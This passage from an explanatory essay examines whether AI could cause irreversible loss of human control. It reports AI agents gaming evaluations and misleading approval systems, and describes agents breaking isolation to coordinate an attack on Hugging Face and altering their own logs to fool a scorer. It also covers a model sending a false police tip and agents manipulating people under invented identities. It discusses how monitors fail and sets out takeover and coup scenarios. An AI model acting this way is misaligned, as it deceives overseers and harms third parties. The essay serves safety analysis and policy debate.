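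A monitor that read the agents' work, including their reasoning, found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or tried to mislead the system that approved their plans. None of this cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported. But this count includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the agents weren't trying very hard to hide it.

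Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, create training data for a stronger one, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That's impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the stronger model was only two points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models now gain that much in less than a month, going by METR's estimate.

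All of this worked because Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had good tests, and they say the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. An agent can't work on a failure that nobody has thought to test for. Some failures may appear only when a system works alone for days, so each experiment would take days instead of half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that the loop would speed up both alignment and capability research, but that capability would improve faster because its feedback comes sooner. That would be a problem even if every agent were honest.

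### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity instead of its answers. In principle this avoids much of the evaluation problem, because people could tell that something is wrong without understanding an answer if the internal activity shows that the model represents its answer as false. Interpretability could also reveal reasoning about graders that a model never writes down. Højmark and colleagues list findings from internal activity among the evidence that today's models are reward-seeking.

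In the interview with Reed, Irving said that AI companies plan to use interpretability as one way to monitor their models closely, so that they can catch bad behaviour and eliminate it. A monitor can help with this without explaining the whole network. If it catches a third of deceptive actions, it will soon catch a system that deceives people often.

But researchers can misread a model's internal activity, and they have few independent ways to check their interpretation. If a company trains its models until a monitor of that activity stops raising alarms, the result may be models that the monitor can't read. Interpretability also helps mainly against deception. If a system recommends a bad research plan because it has misjudged the plan, its internal activity would look honest.

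### Does evidence from weaker systems carry over?

Irving told Reed that the leading companies all plan to combine some form of scalable oversight with close monitoring and training AI to have good character. He thinks this could work, but sees no strong argument that it will. In his view, AI will go through a "phase shift" between human level and superintelligence, and all the companies' evidence comes from before that shift, which leaves open whether good behaviour will survive it.

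Irving and Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, already disagreed about this in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. According to Irving, Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving is less confident of this, partly because of his experience with Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind built in about 2022. Sparrow had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things, but when the team then trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems.

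Irving accepts that better models generalize better. Chen and colleagues' results give this some support, since their methods still worked on unfamiliar tests and larger models, but those models were all much weaker than people in important ways. Irving also points out that when a capability experiment fails, developers get a weak model, notice, and try again, but they may not get a second attempt after a serious enough alignment failure.

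There is already limited evidence about AI beyond human level. AI outperforms nearly everyone at parts of mathematics and programming, and people have kept control of those systems and used their results. This is some reason to doubt that everything changes at a single threshold. However, people can check most of that work with a proof checker or a set of tests, so their experience with it is weak evidence about work they would have to judge for themselves. A slow takeoff would give them time to learn from systems slightly better than experts at such work. In a takeoff lasting months, they might get those systems and much stronger ones in the same year.

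Irving proposes more theoretical research. Resolution plans to study mathematical models and small experiments that reproduce the difficulties of supervising something smarter than the supervisor. AI could do much of this work, because people can check a proof no matter how capable the system that found it. A proof might show, for example, that one family of training methods fails against a certain kind of deception, so companies could drop those methods. But a theorem applies only to systems that satisfy its assumptions, and someone would still have to judge whether a real superintelligence does.

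## What "game over" would mean: forms of lost control and whether greater intelligence is enough to cause it

A company that releases a seriously flawed AI model can usually withdraw it, pay for the damage and train a better one. The last step of the argument is that if people misjudged a sufficiently capable system, they could not correct the mistake and would lose control of it for good.

### When a mistake becomes permanent

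"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two prominent definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report describes AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A model that ignores its operators for a weekend, until an engineer unplugs it, meets the first definition but not the second. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that definitions also differ on whether the AI must be superintelligent.

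*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control as the ability to set goals and achieve them. By this definition, people can lose some control to systems far below superintelligence, and this has long been possible. Someone who opens a video app to watch one clip and ends up watching for two hours has lost a little control. "Game over" is the extreme case of this loss, in which humanity permanently loses nearly all its influence over the future.

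Losing control is therefore game over only if it is irreversible. A financial crash, a month-long blackout or even a war caused by AI would not qualify if people could rebuild afterwards and decide what to do about AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the same test, defining humanity as permanently disempowered only when it has lost both its influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it. By this definition, people could be permanently disempowered while still alive and prosperous.

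People could easily miss the point of no return, when their decisions can no longer change the outcome. Suppose a government lets AI run its air defences. At first, the government could switch the AI off and send crews back to the radar stations. Ten years later, it has dismissed the crews and closed the schools that trained them. It can still switch the AI off, but it won't, because that would leave the country undefended.

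Nobody could be certain that humans had lost control permanently, because that would be a prediction about the future. Many governments that looked permanent have fallen, often because a ruler died, soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, or a rival country grew stronger. But AI systems don't age, and machines could replace the soldiers, so history is a weaker reason for hope here than under an ordinary dictatorship.

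### Four outcomes under one name

People use "game over" for at least four outcomes, which differ in who makes the decisions afterwards.

| Outcome | Who decides afterwards | Whether people survive | What reversal would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by AI systems | AI systems with goals of their own | Many might die, but not necessarily everyone | Defeating systems that are more capable than people, or persuading them to give up power |
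| Gradual disempowerment | People on paper, AI-run companies and governments in practice | At first, perhaps in comfort; later this is uncertain | Rebuilding human skills and institutions while depending on AI for nearly everything |
| A small group ruling through AI | The group | Mostly, if the group wants them to | A split in the group, or AI systems that refuse its orders |
| Extinction | No human | No | Nothing could reverse it |

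**Sudden takeover.** In a lecture that *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes, Paul Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", as people do on Earth today. Anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon after. Even if they didn't, he would regard the takeover as the end of human self-determination.

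*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI system attacking them. It argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because these institutions need people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and reasonably content, even when it doesn't care about them.

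If AI does the work instead, that reason disappears. People can still vote and shop, but they have less to bargain with. If an institution already has an incentive to do something harmful, AI may help it do so more effectively. The losses reinforce each other. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on influencing the law, and the law then affects who owns the next generation of AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end with people unable to command resources or influence events at all.

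Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of power shrinks, though they may be getting richer. If human incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, people's share of the economy would fall to a fiftieth of its previous level, yet most people would probably feel that things were going well. Absolute disempowerment means people can no longer secure even their basic needs. Relative disempowerment could become absolute because people would by then have little power to prevent it.

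Reversal would be hard because each step makes sense to whoever takes it. A company that refuses to replace its staff with cheaper AI loses customers to companies that do. Countries face the same pressure from each other. But *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted. People who lose their jobs can vote, strike and sue for years before those powers become worthless, and a slower process gives them more time. This outcome therefore fits poorly with a timeline of months. An intelligence explosion could speed it up, but governments and companies would still have to choose to hand over their work that quickly.

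**Rule by a small group.** In the third outcome, AI follows instructions, but only a few people control it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three things that would make this more likely: AI workers loyal only to the head of an institution, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access for a few people to the most useful capabilities. Traditional coups need the cooperation of many officers and officials, any of whom can refuse or reveal the plot, but someone with enough obedient AI would need far fewer people.

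Davidson and colleagues see a close parallel between AI takeover and people using AI to seize power. In both, somebody develops superhuman AI that then seizes power, either for itself or for the people who control it. Their report is mainly about a single country, but they think a group that had seized power in the leading AI country might go on to dominate the world. A human ruler might be easier to reason with than an AI system with alien goals, and would eventually die or hand over power, possibly to someone better. But a ruler could use AI to choose successors and watch everyone, which would remove many of the usual ways a regime ends.

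**Extinction.** Killing everyone is much harder than taking power from them. People live on every continent in very different conditions, and some would probably survive most disasters. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and that evidence for one step in the argument is not evidence for the rest.

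The usual explanation of how AI could cause human extinction begins with a takeover. If AI systems held all the power, they could destroy the environment people need just by using the land, energy and materials for something else. Extinction is therefore a possible result of a takeover, and someone can expect a takeover but doubt that everyone would die. A superintelligence might need very few of its resources to spare a few million people, but whether it would do so depends on its goals.

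### What intelligence would have to be combined with

Governments employ physicists who understand nuclear weapons far better than any minister does, yet the ministers remain in charge. Greater intelligence would lead to an AI takeover only if four other things were also true: the AI systems have goals that conflict with people's, they have the means to act on those goals, enough of them work together, and people's attempts to stop them fail.

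If someone gave each of these four premises an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it held, the chance of all four would be 41%. At 50% each, it would be 6%. People who disagree moderately about each premise can therefore reach very different conclusions about the whole argument.

The premise of **conflicting goals** doesn't require an AI to be hateful or conscious. Sienicki and Sienicki explain that a system pursuing almost any goal may do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. For example, a system asked to cure a disease can't do so after it has been shut down. They add that not every capable AI must seek power, because this depends on its objective and constraints. A system whose only goal is to answer the question in front of it would gain little from seeking power.

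Christiano worries about this premise because he doesn't think anyone has a reliable way to make it false. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better. AI might also find new ones during the explosion, but people would then be relying on AI systems to solve the control problem without already knowing whether those systems were reliable.

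**The means to act.** A model in a data centre has no hands, money or legal authority. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines Christiano's scenario, in which AI gains power in stages. AI agents inside a company gain effective control of it and copy themselves to computers outside it. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take control of the infrastructure that runs on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government.

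The beginning of this scenario is easier to believe than the end. AI companies already give agents access to their code and chips to automate research. Armies are different because people operate their tanks and rifles. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra's answer that by then governments and militaries may depend fully on the same AI systems. That might happen, but it would result from many human decisions, and most armies take years to adopt new equipment.

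Copies of one AI model might coordinate more easily than human conspirators, who have to find and trust each other. The copies have had the same training and probably have similar goals, so they may not need to negotiate much. But similar goals can still conflict. If each copy seeks a high score for itself, one might report the others to earn points.

**Failed resistance.** Christiano argues that people wouldn't act as one side, even though they vastly outnumber the staff of any AI company and control the power stations. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government took drastic action against AI, people might not be able to tell whether they were seeing an AI attack, a government abusing its power, or a company abusing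 AI, and some would resist the government.

This is plausible because people already disagree in this way about real emergencies. It is also the premise that needs the least superhuman ability, since human propagandists manage it with far fewer resources. But people who no longer trust anything they read online will also distrust an AI system's attempts to recruit them.

### Christiano's odds

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September Christiano warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. He gave figures in November. On Patel's podcast he said the risk of a takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. In his Toronto lectures he gave a conditional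 estimate of "something like a coin flip" for the risk over three years.

Reports describe that condition differently. Wells says it was that AI development continues as fast as possible. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) says it was that AI companies fail to take proactive steps. These are not quite the same, since a company could take some safety measures and still develop AI very quickly, but 50% is not Christiano's overall forecast in either version. According to Wells, Christiano hopes governments will intervene and make the real risk lower.

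The two estimates are consistent. A steady risk of about 21% a year adds up to 50% over three years, and Christiano said that much of the risk lies beyond the first year. He also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If "significantly more" than 10% means 15–20%, and only a superintelligence could take over, then his estimates imply that a superintelligence arriving within the year has a roughly even chance of taking over in that same year. That even chance depends on the four premises, while the one-in-three chance depends on how fast AI improves.

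The recent change is mostly in the speed of AI progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to METR's findings at Anthropic and to hundreds of mathematical results AI had produced in about a month. Both are evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but not that a more capable AI would seize power. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016. Christiano was already giving talks on *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* in early 2023.

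Ryan Greenblatt, who has worked through takeover scenarios of his own, is less alarmed about the near term. In August he put the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35–40%, according to StationLM's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), a summary of his interview with Patel. His estimate covers fourteen years and came before METR's report on Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and hosts the lectures Christiano gave, has said that 10% would be a reasonable figure for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. On another occasion he said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%. All of these numbers are personal judgments, because there is no record of past takeovers to calibrate them against.

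### How much of a lead is enough

To win, an AI system would need what Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete domination of the world. Bostrom thought a fast takeoff would make it much more likely that a single project gained one.

To see why, suppose the leading company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both follow the same path. If takeoff lasts three months, the rival hasn't started its own takeoff when the leader reaches superintelligence, so the rival's AI is still at roughly human level. If takeoff lasts three years, the rival is two and a half years into its own by then, and its systems are nearly as good as the leader's. The leader has superintelligence to itself for six months in both cases, but it starts that period with a much larger advantage in the fast one.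 The length of the fast phase (the second clock) therefore affects the time until the point of no return (the third).

Being far ahead for six months would not by itself let a superintelligence dominate, because it would still need time to turn its ideas into weapons, factories, money or influence. It could save a lot of time by using existing resources, including other people's factories and armies, if it could persuade or deceive the people who control them.

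Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that a superintelligence would find a way to do this. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so nobody chooses the systems' goals. In its view, very few possible goals are best served by a world full of healthy, free people. A superintelligence would therefore take the resources people live on, and it might also remove people because they could build a rival superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, concludes that with anything like current methods "the expected outcome is human extinction".

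They don't claim to know how it would happen. The book's detailed takeover story is only an illustration. Yudkowsky has long used chess to make the point. A beginner who plays the best chess program can be confident of losing but can't predict the program's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does.

The chess example works because both sides start with the same pieces. A grandmaster can beat the program if it plays without its queen. Skill can make up for only some material disadvantage, and today people control nearly all the resources, including the power stations, the armies and the chip factories. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people are handing these resources over to AI, and that a patient superintelligence could wait until it had enough. In that case the outcome depends heavily on what people decide to give it, and their best-known critics start from this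 point.

### Power that people would have to hand over

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the debate pays too much attention to intelligence and too little to power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, but are far more powerful because of technology and the institutions that use it. If power comes from these, a clever AI without access to either has little power, and people with AI tools will keep becoming more powerful too.

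They also doubt that extra intelligence helps as much as people assume. Some tasks are hard because the world is unpredictable, and they expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A takeover through manipulation would rely heavily on such persuasion. Their prediction is testable, but it would be unwise to rely on it after a year in which most sceptical forecasts about AI turned out too low.

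Their main argument is that people can control an AI without relying on its good intentions. Companies can limit what a system may access, monitor it, require approval for important actions and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Banks and airlines already handle unreliable parts and untrustworthy employees this way. In their view, organizations will also make a system prove itself in minor jobs before trusting it with major ones, so an AI that would turn the world into paperclips should fail at something like running a shop before it gets that much power.

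The last point is weaker than it sounds, because a system that understands its situation may behave well in minor jobs in order to get a major one. Organizations also may not wait for proof of good behaviour. Anthropic let Claude lead a fast-growing share of its research this year while still reporting new kinds of misbehaviour. Competition gives companies a reason to relax the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. But most institutions adopt AI far more slowly than an AI company does, and a takeover would have to involve more than one company.

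Steckler accepts that agents escaping their test environments is a serious problem, but he doubts that it leads towards rogue AI overthrowing governments by military force. He thinks seizing "hard power" is much more difficult than many safety researchers suggest. He would rather they concentrate on badly controlled AI in military systems, which could do enormous harm without taking over. Many of the same precautions would help against both dangers, and he expects defence officials to listen to warnings about badly controlled military AI but dismiss warnings about an AI takeover.

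### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The closest real event to the start of Christiano's scenario is the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them managed to communicate. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Early accounts had suggested that only one agent, or a few, had broken out of a test.

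Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the benchmark. They worked together to find a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scoring worked. METR found no sign that stealing answers was the main aim. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they didn't use them because they believed the scoring system would check how they had got them.

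Three of METR's findings bear on the premises. The agents joined the attack even though their reasoning showed that they recognized it as unethical and outside their task. They also cooperated more than the investigators expected. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours quickly joined it. The feared competition for points and betrayal among copies of a model did not occur here, though some of their joint projects broke down into conflict.

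The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. METR found altered entries, all of them small and obvious tests, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. As far as it could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, wrote that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Whether they meant to fool a scorer or a person may not matter much in practice, because someone investigating an incident would read the same records.

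But the agents in this attack did not try to gain power for its own sake, hold on to what they had seized or resist being shut down. Most of their activity ended when their runs did, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. They never found the general method of cheating they were looking for. They also spent days trying to defeat a check that they wrongly believed was on. OpenAI had never switched it on, so using the answers they already had would have worked.

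Even agents whose only goal is a high score could be dangerous. Whoever controls the computers that assign the score controls the score, so a much more capable system with this goal could have a motive to take control of those computers and keep people away from them. Nobody has seen a system do this, but the July agents took a step in that direction when they attacked another company to learn about their scorer.

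METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked within a scope OpenAI had agreed to. They had to rely on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. They did not examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its systems after the period METR studied.

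Cotra (2026), one of the investigators of the incident, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it feels more than 50% of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She presents this as a personal view. The comparison makes sense for motives and teamwork, which changed dramatically. It is harder to defend for the means to act, because breaking into a technology company is a very small part of defeating a government.

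Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, argues that calling the agents in such events "rogue" treats them like disobedient people and can hide the role of the companies that built, tested and failed to contain them. That is a fair warning about blame, but it doesn't make the behaviour less dangerous. Moody also describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people, a small example of the ability Christiano expects an AI system to use against human resistance.

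BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a summary of an earlier METR report, says that the agents METR studied showed no evidence of seeking power over the long term. This counts against the idea that capable AI must want control, at least at present levels of capability. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because none of these agents could have succeeded in taking control, and an AI that could succeed might behave differently.

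### Rival systems and obedient ones

A takeover might also fail because other AI systems prevented it. If several companies have models of similar ability, people could use one company's model to monitor another's, and a model that expected to be exposed would have a reason not to attempt a takeover. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that cooperation between AI systems against people would be fragile if developers gave them different training, different goals and little opportunity to communicate.

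This works only if the rivals are similar in ability, which is more likely in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. They also have to side with people, and two AI systems that both want more freedom might gain more from making a deal than from reporting each other. In the July attack, a second OpenAI model joined the first and accounted for about 5% of the activity METR studied. This is limited evidence of how rivals would behave, because both models came from the same company and neither had instructions to watch the other. A balance of power between AI systems also protects people only for as long as they have something to contribute to it, much as medieval peasants gained little from their lords being evenly matched.

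The most hopeful possibility is that the first superintelligence does what people ask. A system can be both highly intelligent and obedient, and Good's claim about the last invention applied only to a docile machine. If developers succeed in building such a system, the premise about conflicting goals is false, and the system won't take over the world even if it could. It could also help people understand and restrain less trustworthy systems.

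Success would still leave open whom the system obeys. If it carries out any order from the company that owns it, it prevents a takeover by AI but makes Davidson's coup much easier. If it obeys each of its millions of users, companies and governments could still stop needing those users, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. To keep people in general in charge, the system would have to refuse some orders from its makers, who would have to build it that way while they still had the choice.

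## Whether people could notice and stop it in time

People could still stop a system that aims for control before it succeeds. Somebody would have to notice that something is wrong, somebody with authority would have to decide to intervene, and the intervention would have to work. Companies and governments often take months over each of these steps. That might be fast enough if takeoff lasts ten years, but if it lasts six months, all three steps and the arguments about whether takeoff has begun have to fit into that time. Paul Christiano told Patel that today's risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for people to notice in time and respond properly.

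### A threshold at twice the speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for one of the warning signs, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version in force since July sets two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect that capabilities are improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

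This wording makes the threshold easier to cross than it looks, because Anthropic only has to expect the doubling and AI only has to be a plausible cause of it. In a securities filing in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared the policy with METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

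One could dispute that reading because the fastest sustained period before AI helped much may have been faster than METR's baseline. Tadepalli's argument about extra computing power for experiments is also relevant to the second condition, although even he thinks AI caused a good part of the acceleration. The bigger problem is that METR's estimate is so uncertain that nobody could name the week in which the pace passed 2, and people could argue for months about whether it had.

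METR published its verdict on the models of 15 July sixteen weeks later, on 5 November, and found that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the growth model, if r is 2 and the first doubling takes two months, software becomes four times as efficient in less than sixteen weeks.

A company can also watch for the wrong event. METR objected in its review of Anthropic's February risk report that the report's argument did not account for substantial acceleration before AI had fully automated research. The threshold in the July policy covers such acceleration.

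### Months to find small mistakes

Companies have been slow to notice things much simpler than a change in the pace of research. In July, while Anthropic was testing its models or using them internally, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

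Another mistake lasted much longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's report of the same name, notes that the company had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter. The disclosure changed Anthropic's risk rating for chemical and biological weapons.

The table sets these delays beside the length of a fast explosion in the growth model.

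| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Gap in Anthropic's filter, before the company noticed it | 11 months |
| Five doublings of software efficiency, with r at 2 | 5.6 months |
| From the 15 July models to METR's published review | Nearly 4 months |
| False police tip, until Anthropic had detected and reported it | About 2 months |

These examples may paint too pessimistic a picture. A stray web form is minor, and companies presumably look harder for signs of a takeover. Anthropic itself also disclosed the filter gap. But nothing was trying to hide that gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face altered some of their own records, so investigators can't assume that a more dangerous system would leave accurate ones.

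### What outsiders can check

People outside a company learn about its strongest models late. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and that the August edition revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Brinsa points out that such a model can already be helping to build its successor while the public record covers only the previous generation. A period of rapid progress lasting months could begin and end between two reports.

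Independent evaluators see more, but usually under conditions the company sets. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could then edit.

An even narrower outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any of their conclusions.

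Anthropic's redactions to the larger assessment of its research speed had more effect. METR acknowledged that they left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is reasonable if the aim is to slow the whole industry down. But it also means that the more alarming the evidence is, the harder it is to publish, because facts that show an acceleration may also help a rival copy it.

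Still, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. An evaluator working under the same terms could raise an alarm but might not be able to prove that it was justified. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would let officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

Outside evaluators' access is improving. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting a permanent team of outside evaluators with much the same access as employees. He compared the arrangement to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators already inside the company could notice an acceleration within days, but they would then need someone able to act on it.

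### What the law can order

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic, distinguishes risk evaluation, the ability to track how dangerous AI development is, from capability restraint, the ability to hold it back when safety requires. American law has recently done more for risk evaluation than for capability restraint.

From 1 January 2027, New York will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California already requires reports within 15 days. Both deadlines are short enough to be useful even in a takeoff lasting months, but a company can't report an incident it hasn't found. In the case of the Philadelphia tip, a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the weeks before Anthropic knew.

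Even after receiving a report, officials have no power under New York's or California's law to halt a training run or keep a company from using a model internally. New York's law also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. California's law adds protection for whistleblowers. Illinois will require annual independent audits, but only from 2028, and Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027.

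OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are voluntary and include internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which also reports that the federal government is considering making them legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

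The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in Congress in September, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists. A ban on precursors may cover systems that millions of people already use, but waiting until superintelligence is unmistakable would be too late. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

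The bill has already been waiting for almost three months, about half the length of the fast explosion in the table. In June, Amodei compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. Legislators could avoid this delay by giving an agency emergency powers in advance. Amodei now wants the government to be able to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, or from training or using it internally, through a well-defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Eli Lifland supports this but expects bitter disputes over individual decisions, because the science of risk assessment is so poor.

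The usual alternative to such powers is liability, which makes companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that companies should stay liable even when they comply with AI legislation, and that liability alone isn't enough. Liability gives a company a reason to avoid accidents it would survive and have to pay for, but after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to award damages.

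### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Companies could act faster than Congress, but antitrust law may keep them from acting together. It restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint promise to improve products more slowly looks a lot like the kind of agreement it is meant to prevent. Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

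Days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown already amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough, since companies mainly need to know in advance what they may discuss.

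A company could also pause by itself. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which one leading company halts capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if nobody else joins. Each company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much simpler than negotiating a definition for everybody.

Irving thinks a unilateral pause may even be easier to get than a promise from companies to pause if others do. Such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies tend not to do. A unilateral pause should also be safer under antitrust law, because it needs no agreement. But if it leads other companies to pause too, somebody could make the same allegation that the subscribers made.

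### Waiting periods and speed limits

Some rules would work even if nobody noticed a problem in time, because they would apply automatically. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes one in an outline for federal legislation. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait.

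Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate what these measures would achieve.

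| Measure | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | SAR | About 2 months |
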